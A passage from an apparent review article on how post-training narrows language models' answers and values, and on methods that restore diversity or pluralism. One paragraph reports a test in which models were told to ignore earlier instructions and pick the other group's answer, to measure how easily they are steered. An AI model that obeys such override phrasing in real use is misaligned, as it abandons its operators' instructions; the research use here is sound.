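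Their own results for summaries contradict this. On Reddit posts, the distance between summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also got much worse. The judge had preferred Think's news summaries to reference summaries 98% of the time, but this dropped to 50%. The recovered variety may therefore have consisted largely of bad summaries, though it still counts as a recovery by the measure used in the rest of the study.

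### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Some of the variety a base model loses in post-training is wrong answers, which are not worth keeping. A program can check the answers to six of the tasks, so Karouzos and colleagues could compare the fall in distance among all answers with the fall among correct ones. If variety drops only because errors disappear, the correct answers should stay as varied as before.

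The result depended heavily on the task. For instructions with checkable constraints on content or format, 83% of the fall in variety also appeared among the correct answers. For three sets of maths problems, the figure was 57 to 64%. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it was below 10%, and almost all of the lost variety came from wrong answers. For MBPP, another programming set, the reported figure is 38%, but calculating it from the listed average distances gives more than 60%.

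These comparisons are imperfect because the base model's correct answers come mostly from the easier problems, while Think's come from easy and hard ones alike. On HumanEval, the base model solved only 14% of the problems even with 16 attempts, so there were very few correct programs to compare.

When a model's correct answers are all similar, repeated attempts add little. Taking a vote among 16 answers to each school maths problem raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. The base model got at least one of its 16 answers right on 95% of the problems, about the same as Think, so on these problems post-training mostly made the model reliable at something it could already do.

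That fits an earlier, more reassuring account. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argued that the apparent loss of diversity is mostly quality control, along with a move towards fuller single answers. They compared the 7-billion-weight base version of Llama 2 with its post-trained version, Llama 2 Chat. One test used 434 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pay gap is a myth, and another used 50 open-ended requests for information or advice.

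Chat's answers were about twice as similar to each other as the base model's on the contested questions, and three times as similar on the open-ended ones, by a simple count of shared words. They were also much longer, eleven times as long on the contested questions. For each Chat answer, Lake and colleagues drew five base answers and had GPT-4 judge how helpful each one was and whether the Chat answer covered its content. The base answers with content that Chat had left out tended to be unhelpful. When GPT-4 sorted the answers to contested questions by position, the base model's were mostly "yes" or "no", while Chat's were mostly "both".

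In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the model had become less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic. This looks like a collapse when measured by how much answers differ from each other, but a person who reads only one answer learns more from Chat.

This reply is fairly convincing for contested factual questions. But the test was small, and GPT-4, itself a post-trained model, may rate chatbot-style answers as more helpful. However, long answers tend to share more words than short ones, which exaggerates the rise in similarity. This supports the claim that little was lost.

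The reply works less well for requests whose answers can't be merged. One story can't contain the other stories the base model might have written, and a survey of metaphors doesn't help someone who wants just one. Lake and colleagues deliberately left out coding, rewriting and summarisation. Quality control also doesn't fully explain why Olmo 3's correct answers became less varied. It is still unclear how far the reply applies to questions about values. Karouzos and colleagues measured differences between answers and acknowledge that they can't tell which perspectives disappeared, so part of the fall in diversity on PRISM could come from the move to fuller answers that Lake and colleagues describe.

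### When a model acquires its values

Bhatia and colleagues directly tracked models' values through post-training. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had each model answer every question five times at many points in training. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

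Researchers first fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on one of two popular datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, which contains machine-written tasks. Neither dataset was made to teach values, but both changed the values the models expressed. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from the smallest Llama model by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

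Preference training on two standard datasets then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal to none, which understates some of their results. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer after training on UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets. PPO is the usual algorithm for training against a reward model, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

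| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A shift of 0.27 is not negligible compared with the 0.38 from SFT, but most changes were small. This is probably because the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style, so they provided little signal about values.

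To test answers that do differ in values, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Training on these pairs with DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. SimPO raised support by 0.15, and PPO hardly changed it, probably because of its divergence penalty. A smaller β made PPO move the model further, as expected from the formula, but they report that it made DPO move the model less. In DPO, β also scales the size of each update, so a run that stops early may move the model less with a small β even though its optimum is further away.

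### Does a mixed dataset produce a mixed model?

A developer who wants a model to reflect several groups might put all their opinions into the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differ. They compared Democrats with Republicans, and also compared groups by education and religion. They reworded each training question 25 times and built 11 datasets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

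They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion weights in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. They then counted how often each model's answers matched one group rather than the other. They call a majority amplified if its share of these matches exceeds its share of the dataset.

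On reworded versions of the training questions, the models leaned towards the majority more than the dataset did, by an average of 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points, depending on the model and the groups. The largest possible average was 25 points, because a dataset that is already 90% one-sided, for example, leaves only 10 points to add. On questions that the training had not covered, the models still leaned towards the majority, but less than the dataset did in eight of nine comparisons.

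The main score counts only the option that a model ranks highest. A model that had perfectly learned a 60:40 split on every question would therefore always rank the majority's answer first and appear to have erased the minority. Liu and colleagues report that amplification remains when they use the full probabilities, but that the ranking of the training methods may change. Their finding that sequences ending in GRPO amplified least is therefore less certain than their finding that amplification occurs.

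The formula predicts that DPO will amplify the majority. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, the value at which the formula turns a 60% majority into 98%. The gains they measured were much smaller, which suggests that real training falls well short of the optimum. SFT's results are harder to explain, because its penalty is smallest when the model matches the dataset's proportions, yet it amplified the majority about as strongly as DPO did. Making the models reason before answering brought them closer to the proportions in the data.

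The datasets also left out some opinions before training began. Every example from a group gave that group's most common answer, even where the two groups' full distributions of answers were similar. If 55% of Democrats choose an option, the dataset omits the answers of the other 45%. A balanced dataset of this kind represents only the majority view in each group, so it falls short of distributional pluralism.

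Once a model leans one way, some methods correct it more easily than others. Liu and colleagues made 11 versions of Llama 3.1 whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99%. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset brought all of them to about even. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. Some training sequences with GRPO couldn't restore balance with any mixture of answers.

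Two models that look equally neutral can also differ greatly in how easily they are steered, depending on how they were trained. When told to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer, models that had been balanced throughout two stages of training changed 58% of the relevant answers. Models that had started partisan and become balanced later changed only 5 to 7%.

A model can pick up another model's leanings by training on its answers to unrelated questions. Liu and colleagues had pairs of models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets of maths, knowledge and common-sense problems, then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models took on some of their teachers' leanings in every comparison, though the training data contained no opinion questions. Since much SFT data comes from other models, developers may give their models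 values they didn't choose.

### Whether the narrowing begins in pretraining

Fortier and colleagues argue that models learn in pretraining which answers to give most often. Part of their evidence is that a chatbot-style opening was enough to make base models repeat themselves. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the collapse in diversity to post-training. These claims are mostly compatible, because pretraining can determine which answer is most common while post-training determines how much more common it is than the others. In the formula for the optimum, the reference model sets each answer's starting share and the reward widens the differences between the shares.

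SFT may also narrow answers by making the model write nearly always as an assistant. A base model might continue a prompt as a poem, a forum post or a textbook, and its variety comes partly from mixing these kinds of writing. If the base model's assistant-style answers were already uniform, this change of role would explain some of the 62% drop in the Think line. Lake and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that base models prompted with a few example answers and hints about content produced answers about as similar to a post-trained model's as that model's answers were to each other.

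The change of role can't fully explain the drop, though. Think and Instruct are both assistants with the same pretraining, yet after SFT one had 38% of the base's diversity and the other 62%. Running the base model on the same 15 tasks with an assistant's opening words would help show how much of the drop comes from the role and how much from the data.

The disagreement over whether SFT or DPO reduces variety more also looks smaller on inspection. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing, while Think lost most of its variety in SFT. A stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left, so the stage with the largest drop should differ between models. Likewise, Bhatia and colleagues found that how much DPO changed a model's values depended on how much the paired answers differed in values.

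Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning can do more than amplify what pretraining favoured. Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can't introduce a new favourite. But Bhatia and colleagues gave the same base model different dominant positions by changing the SFT data, and Liu and colleagues moved one model from almost complete agreement with Republicans to almost complete agreement with Democrats. Opinions may be easier to change than metaphors, because supporting or opposing a policy is a familiar response that a base model can already produce, whereas calling time a sandwich is not. The evidence also conflicts with the claim that post-training loses little of value, at least for stories and for tasks where correct answers became more alike.

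## Fine-tuning methods that preserve or add diversity

Researchers have tried to counter the narrowing that post-training causes by giving raters a wider choice of answers, changing the formula that training maximises, training a model on a range of answers, or training several variants of one model for different groups. Nearly all the tests use fairly small open models, so nobody knows how large the gains would be in a commercial assistant.

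### Giving raters a real choice

In ordinary preference training, a developer samples a few candidate replies from a model and asks people to pick one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) argues that a varied panel of raters isn't enough, because the candidates must also differ in the respect on which the raters disagree. It gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One person would want a reply that draws on their faith, and another would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If every candidate is secular, both people pick a secular reply, and the data don't show their disagreement.

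The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each, most of them selected to express different values. The researchers scored the choices on two scales often used in studies of world values, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. When replying in English, almost all of the 21 models tested were secular-rational and self-expressive, but only 41% of people's scores fell in the same region.

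Taking more independent samples adds diversity slowly. If a model gives a traditional reply with probability *q*, four independent samples include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)⁴. For *q* = 4%, that is only 15%, the same as the average Zhang and colleagues measured across models. They also asked a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". This is a simple form of negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes similar ones less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%.

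To test whether this helps training, they took prompts from PRISM and collected ordinary samples from one model, ordinary samples from 21 models, and varied sets from one model. GPT-4o picked the candidate closest to a chosen value, such as traditional, and they trained Llama models on its picks. With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the originals in little more than half of comparisons, about what chance would give. With varied candidates, they did so in about 70 to 90%. Because GPT-4o both picked the training replies and scored the results, the experiment shows that varied candidates made a value learnable, but not whether people who hold that value would like the new replies. The win rates also don't show whether the replies got worse in other ways.

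Zhang and colleagues then used varied candidate replies to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidates, so a developer can estimate what share of people prefer each reply. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in their own words, and the median rater made 67 comparisons, so researchers have some data for modelling individuals' preferences.

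Raters still choose only among replies that a model has written, so a view the model never produces can't be chosen. They also have limited control over how developers use their choices. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that managers and clients, rather than raters, often decide which values to prioritise.

### Weighting variety separately

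Even when the data record disagreement, the usual objective can erase it. At a common setting, its optimum turns a 60% majority among raters into about 98% of the model's answers. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace this to the KL penalty, which does two jobs with one weight. It keeps the trained model *π* close to the reference model *π*₀, and it also keeps the answers varied. The two jobs correspond to two terms:

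KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) = *H*(*π*, *π*₀) − *H*(*π*).

Here *H*(*π*) = −Σ *π*(*y*) log *π*(*y*) is the entropy of the trained model's answers, and *H*(*π*, *π*₀) = −Σ *π*(*y*) log *π*₀(*y*) is the cross-entropy, which is large when the trained model often writes things that the reference model rarely would. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own weight and maximises

Σ *π*(*y*) *r*(*y*) + α *H*(*π*) − β *H*(*π*, *π*₀).

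The best possible model is then

*π**(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*)^(β/α) exp(*r*(*y*)/α).

Setting α = β gives ordinary preference training, which can match the raters' proportions only if the model starts out giving each answer equally often. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the model's starting proportions matter little. For example, if 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a model that gave A 20% of the time before training would give it 78% of the time afterward.

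The method uses the same paired judgements as DPO. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on a standard preference dataset and compared 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They combined three measures of variety with three of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations, and a better trade-off than the best of several sampling methods on six. Raising the temperature makes every token less predictable, so errors accumulate over a long text and the model soon writes nonsense. A larger α evens out the probabilities of whole replies, while the most preferred reply remains the most likely.

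In mathematics, the benefit depended on the difficulty of the problem. With 128 attempts at each hard school problem, the method solved 10% more problems than DPO, and it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems, since variety mostly adds wrong attempts when a model already has a good way to solve a problem.

The formula gives proportional representation only at settings where quality had begun to fall. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% better access to education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the rewards reflect these shares and the model starts with no preference, ordinary training with β = 0.1 produces a model that answers with the minimum wage over 99.99% of the time. Doubling α lowers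 this only to 99.2%. Matching the survey takes α = 1, ten times the ordinary value, but they found that the method worked best somewhere between those two values. One likely reason is that raters make mistakes, which a model that matched their proportions would reproduce. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset used for the chat tests, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to chance.

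### Dividing the reward by the probability

Reinforcement learning can also favour one good answer over another that is just as good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by the fact that a common answer collects its reward more often than a rare one. Let outcome *i* have probability *pᵢ* and reward *rᵢ*, and let *aᵢ* be its reward minus the current average. In a simplified model of training, the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

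d/d*t* log(*pᵢ*/*pⱼ*) = *pᵢaᵢ* − *pⱼaⱼ*.

Suppose a problem has two correct answers, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.2. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The rate is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the more common correct answer becomes more likely relative to the other, even though both earn the same reward.

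Inverse probability scaling replaces the reward *rᵢ* with *rᵢ*/*pᵢ*. The rate becomes

(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*) − (*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*) Σ *rₖ*,

or −0.4 in the example, so the two correct answers move closer together. Training comes to rest when *pᵢ* = *rᵢ*/Σ *rₖ*, with each correct answer at 50%. In practice, the algorithm estimates the probabilities from a group of attempts. If 12 of 16 attempts give one correct answer and 4 give the other, each of the 12 earns 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each of the 4 earns 1/0.25 = 4. Both answers then collect 16 in total.

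Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable under the ordinary objective, even with equal rewards. Their equation only partly supports this. If every possible outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the model wouldn't change. With the usual KL penalty, equally rewarded answers also keep their original proportions at the optimum. Training does push the model towards common answers, but only when some answers earn lower rewards than others, and the KL penalty can limit the effect.

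The correction did well on puzzles with many valid solutions, such as finding every causal diagram that fits a set of experiments. A language model trained with ordinary GRPO found 16% of the valid diagrams, and with the correction it found 44%. On puzzles about three-dimensional shapes, the figure rose from 32% to 90%. The 44% came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and another setting, and the others ranged from 18% to 42%. With four attempts per group, the probability estimates were so coarse that the correction did little better than ordinary GRPO.

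The method promotes variety among good answers, and none of the tests concerned values. It also depends on bad answers earning a reward close to zero. If one excellent answer earns 1 and a thousand poor ones earn 0.01 each, the poor ones together get 10/11 of the probability. Finally, the algorithm has to count how often each outcome occurs, but no two essays are identical, so a developer who wanted varied opinions would first have to group essays by position. That grouping would determine which differences training protects.

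### Training on a range of answers

Other researchers add a bonus for variety to the reward or to preference training. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) report that these methods balance variety and validity somewhat better. For their own method, which uses no reward, they assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Each task has many acceptable outputs, such as one person's answers to a survey, poems in a given form, or random draws from an urn.

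Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by several outputs in random order, each preceded by its question if it has one. Only the outputs count toward the training loss. At the first output, the model has only the description to use, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the outputs that fit, in proportion to how often each occurs. At each later output, it can also use the earlier ones. If someone has already given three religious answers to a survey, a fourth becomes more likely. Sorensen and colleagues trained base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, for one pass through the data.

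They tested the results on 22 generation tasks whose outputs a program can check for validity, and on seven sets of questions with known distributions of answers. The figures below are averages over the three model families.

| Measure | Base model | Usual post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different valid outputs in 100 attempts, given a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| The same, given a description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
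| Distance from the target distribution (0 = identical) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

A base model given only a description mostly fails to produce anything valid, while a post-trained one repeats itself. With three examples in the prompt, the base model does almost as well as a model trained with Spectrum Tuning, so the method mainly teaches a base model to follow a description without losing the variety it already had. On distributions, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one.

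The tuned models generally did worse on standard benchmarks than the usual post-trained versions, though about as well as their base models. They often ignored precise instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that being the best chatbot and covering a distribution may conflict so much that developers need a separate model for each. They also leave open how a company could offer a model tuned this way while keeping its safety restrictions.

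Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, pursues distributional pluralism more directly, by training on published survey results. When Americans were asked how much priority the government should give to education spending, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "important", 8.2% "lower" and 3.9% "should not be done". Jo trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights to give the four options those probabilities, and did the same for about a thousand other questions. This avoids a flaw in the datasets of Liu and colleagues, which kept only each group's most common answer.

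On questions left out of training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This distance measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the ordered options, for the two to match. Applying the same temperature adjustment to every question reduced it only to 0.17. Training on one topic usually helped on others as well, especially where opinions are correlated. For example, training on questions about politics brought answers about trust in institutions closer to the public's.

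The side effects were harder to predict. After the survey training, the model got fewer general-knowledge questions right. In a second experiment, Jo trained it on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which improved its general knowledge but damaged its creative writing. It cut off about a third of its stories early, and it gave the first line of a joke without the punchline. The data that caused the damage looked harmless, though a model this small may be unusually fragile.

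### Rewarding coverage in a single reply

Overton pluralism requires a range of viewpoints within a single reply. Fu and colleagues start with descriptions of social situations, each paired with at least five distinct viewpoints that a language model wrote and people later reviewed. They use SFT to teach a model to list perspectives and then summarise them in prose. They then apply GRPO with a reward of up to 1.5 for coverage, up to 0.3 for distinctness and up to 0.2 for format.

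An embedding model measures coverage by pairing the perspectives in a reply with those on the reference list. Each perspective can be paired only once, so a vague sentence can't count as three viewpoints. If a reply contains five perspectives and three of them match different items on a list of six, coverage is 3/6. If two of the five are near-duplicates, distinctness is 4/5. Without the pairing rule, the trained model's score on situations with five viewpoints fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

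An 8-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 27.3 when the prompt asked for many perspectives. After training, it averaged 47.2 without that prompt, compared with 39.2 for GPT-5.4 with it. On a benchmark from outside the training collection, the gain was smaller and GPT-5.4 scored higher. The trained model scored 0.428, up from 0.337 with a prompt alone, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. The 3-billion-weight model that had beaten Modular Pluralism on the original test also fell behind it on this benchmark, scoring 0.359 to the modular system's 0.389. This suggests that the original test did favour the training method.

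The reward also involves a trade-off between coverage and distinctness. Without the bonus for distinctness, the model kept lengthening its replies to get more matches. Weighting distinctness as heavily as coverage lowered the score on five-viewpoint situations from 54.6 to 43.7. GPT-5.4, as a judge, rated the trained models' replies above those of the prompted originals, so this kind of pluralism doesn't seem to make replies worse to read. The main experiments don't cover unrelated skills such as mathematics. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the reference viewpoints may lean towards the values of majority groups, and the reward doesn't encourage a model to go beyond those viewpoints.

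### One variant for each group

A developer can train a separate reward model on each group's judgements, then use each reward model to train a variant of the model. Suppose two groups of equal size compare a spiritual and a secular reply to someone's loss. The spiritual reply is preferred by 80% of the first group and 30% of the second, so its support across both groups is 55%. If the starting model gives each reply half the time and β = 0.1, a single model trained on the pooled judgements gives everyone the spiritual reply about 88% of the time. With separate reward models, the first group's variant almost always gives the spiritual reply, and the second group's almost never does. This serves steerable pluralism by giving each group's majority the reply it prefers, as long as users can choose their variant.

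Among the experiments described here, Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test, training a separate variant for each of four values. In their GRPO runs, the judge's reward depended on the chosen value. The variants learned their values when given varied candidates, but the judge stood in for real groups. Each real group would need enough comparisons to train a reward model, which is a serious obstacle for small communities.

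Developers can store many variants in little space by using adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the base model stays fixed. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights, a typical adapter adds the product of a 4,096 × 16 table and a 16 × 4,096 table. That is about 131,000 new weights, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. In Fu and colleagues' version of Modular Pluralism, six community adapters on a 7-billion-weight Mistral model produce comments, which a 14-billion-weight Qwen model combines. This system averaged 39.2 on their original test, the same as prompted GPT-5.4. They list no result for the Qwen model alone, so it is unclear how much the adapters contributed. The score also measures the combined reply, so it provides little evidence that each adapter represents its community, an assumption Jo calls strong and hard to test.

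### Whether group models stereotype their members

Many people object that a model of a group reduces its members to their average, and the example of the two groups supports this objection. In the first group, 20% of people prefer the secular reply, but their group's variant almost never gives it. In the second, the 30% who prefer the spiritual reply almost never get it either. Separate reward models stop one group from dominating another, but the majority within each group still dominates.

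The survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests this would affect many people. In all five countries, scores clustered around the middle of both value scales, but many people fell in each of the four corners: traditional and survival-oriented, secular and self-expressive, and the two mixed combinations. A single "Brazilian" or "Indian" variant would suit few of them. The survey probably overstates the spread somewhat, because each person's position rests on about 14 choices across the two scales, so someone with moderate views could land in a corner by chance.

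One option is to keep the disagreement within each group. With α = 1 in Soft Preference Learning and an even start, the two variants would give the spiritual reply 80% and 30% of the time. People in the minority would sometimes get the reply they prefer, but not reliably when they wanted it. Another option is to model individuals, as Spectrum Tuning does by including many answers from the same person. This avoids group labels, but the predictions are weak. Given a person's earlier answers to the World Values Survey, Sorensen and colleagues' tuned models predicted the next one correctly 42 to 44% of the time, compared with 41 to 42% for the base models. Asking people what they want may work better than inferring it from their country or past answers.

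### How success on one kind of pluralism fails another

The imagined survey on income inequality shows how differently the methods would behave if each worked perfectly. The table assumes 100 conversations in which users ask for the best policy.

| Method | Replies in 100 conversations | Kind of pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability scaling, equal rewards | 25 for each of the four policies | None of the three |
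| Soft Preference Learning with α = 1, or training on survey shares | 55, 20, 15 and 10 | Distributional |
| Overton reinforcement learning | 100 that each discuss all four | Overton |
| Group reward models or adapters | 100 that favour the choice of the user's group | Steerable |

Spectrum Tuning belongs in the second row when the prompt describes a population, but supports steerable pluralism when the prompt contains one person's earlier answers. Community Alignment doesn't fit in a single row because developers can use its comparisons to train a model towards a group's choices or towards the share of people who made each choice.

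The model that matches the survey mentions only the minimum wage to 55 users in 100. The Overton model's replies would not help a pollster estimate public support. The model with equal rewards has the highest effective number of answers, 4.0 compared with about 3.2 for the model that matches the survey, but it also recommends lower taxes on the wealthy two and a half times as often as the public does.

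## Sampling, prompting and steering after training

After a model is trained, people can still change how varied its answers are and whose views they express. They can change how each token is sampled, reword the prompt, give the model a role, or alter the network's internal activations while it runs. Most of these methods cost far less than training, and users can apply some of them themselves.

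### Temperature, top-p and min-p

Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and has five candidates for the next word, each a single token. Temperature *T* turns each probability *pᵢ* into

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*),

so values above 1 even out the probabilities and values below 1 concentrate them. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.05, the cut-off here is 0.05 × 75%, or 3.75%.

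| Next word | Original | Temperature 2 | Top-p of 0.9 | Min-p of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 75% | 48% | 79% | 76% |
| thief | 12% | 19% | 13% | 12% |
| weaver | 8% | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| train | 4% | 11% | 0 | 4% |
| the | 1% | 6% | 0 | 0 |

Temperature 2 makes the nonsensical "Time is a the" almost six times as likely. If every position carried the same risk, fewer than a third of 20-word answers would avoid such errors. Top-p and min-p make a high temperature safer by removing the least likely words. Without a higher temperature, they slightly reduce variety, because likely words such as "river" gain the probability they remove.

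The idea in an answer depends on only a few of its words, and a post-trained model may give nearly all the probability to one choice for each of them. If "river" has a probability of 99% and "thief" 1%, sampling at temperature 2 still leaves "river" at 91%. Most other words affect only the phrasing. The verb that follows might already be "flows", "runs" or "glides" with similar probabilities, so ten answers can easily express the same idea in different words.

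In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested extreme temperatures on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They sampled 128 answers to each prompt and calculated the Vendi score, or effective number of distinct answers, for those that passed a quality check. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3, with sampling limited to the ten most likely tokens, increased the score from 2.4 to 3.3 for chat answers but cut it from 5.3 to 3.1 for stories. At temperature 5, with sampling limited to the 20 most likely tokens, hardly any stories passed the check. Captions for an image generator did benefit from higher temperatures, perhaps because a muddled caption can still produce a usable image. Users can't adjust the temperature of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 when the model reasons before answering.

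### Verbalized Sampling and the taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the narrowing to the raters who judge answers for preference training, since they tend to favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that raters favour answers that base models give a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more judgements doesn't help, because a reward model that predicts raters perfectly also reproduces their preference for familiar text.

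The formula for the optimum of preference training shows how much a small bias can matter. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality *s*(*y*) plus a bonus for familiarity, α log *π*₀(*y*). The optimum becomes

*π**(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) exp(*s*(*y*)/β).

If all the answers are equally good and α = β, training squares the original probabilities and rescales them. A river that started at 75% in the table would end up at 96%, as it would with sampling at temperature 0.5. When β = 0.1, a slight bias is enough to cause this. Raters would choose an answer 56% of the time over an equally good one that is a tenth as likely. Without the bias, equally good answers would keep their original shares.

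This can't be the whole explanation, since the Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Models also don't always need more variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models, on some datasets, produce more varied text than the text they should match.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a prompt as the remedy. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives its wording as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." A program can then draw one answer according to the stated probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The most typical reply to a request for one coffee joke is a well-known joke, but a typical reply to a request for five has to include four others. The model generates the stated probabilities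 as text, though, and they needn't match how often it would tell each joke if asked for one.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that Verbalized Sampling makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting does, without making answers less accurate or less safe. Later comparisons suggest that most of the gain comes from asking for a list of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method no better than asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage with up to 100 answers was 92.8% with a plain request and 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026), Verbalized Sampling raised GPT-5-mini's score on one measure of diversity only from 2.7 to 2.8, while having the model work from varied outlines raised the score to 7.5.

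### Gacha Decoding

Geng and colleagues go further with the idea of varying the plan. Their method, named after vending machines that dispense random toys, works in steps:

1. The model names the decisions that will shape the answer, up to four for a chat reply or a story.
2. It lists at least 24 options for the first decision (32 for stories), and a separate random number generator picks one, giving each the same chance.
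3. It lists options for the next decision that fit the choices already made, and the generator picks again.
4. After the last decision, the model proposes eight complete ideas, the generator picks one, and the model writes the answer.

For a story about a dog, the first decision might be the setting. If the generator picks historical Japan, the later options include roles for the dog that would never come up in a modern suburb. Choosing one option from each of four successive lists of 32 allows about a million combinations, though many would produce similar stories.

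The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 with 256 answers to each prompt. An answer passed the quality check if a language model scored it above 95% of the average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The effective numbers include only answers that passed.

| Method | Effective number, chat | Passed, chat | Effective number, stories | Passed, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.8 | 95% | 5.5 | 80% |
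| Verbalized Sampling | 4.1 | 95% | 6.9 | 47% |
| Asking for a list | 7.9 | 89% | 5.7 | 19% |
| Random personas | 5.5 | 94% | 8.4 | 84% |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.1 | 80% | 11.8 | 98% |

Asking for a list worked well for chat and badly for stories, probably because a model writes each story less carefully when it puts several in one reply. Gacha Decoding produced the most variety in both, and its stories scored higher than those from ordinary sampling. In chat, however, one in five of its answers failed the check, compared with one in twenty from ordinary sampling. A researcher who collects hundreds of answers can discard the failures, but someone who reads a single reply may get a failure. The story test also favoured particular kinds of variety, because the prompts listed the attributes the researchers would measure, such as genre and setting. The researchers gave every prompting method the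 same list, so the comparison between methods is still fair.

Gacha Decoding needs its separate random number generator. When Opus 4.8 chose from its own lists instead, it favoured options near the middle, and the effective number of chat answers in a smaller test fell from 10.6 to 5.3. The method hardly needs randomness in the model's own sampling. When GPT-OSS always took the most likely token, Gacha Decoding's score for stories fell by 2.5%, while Verbalized Sampling's fell by 86%.

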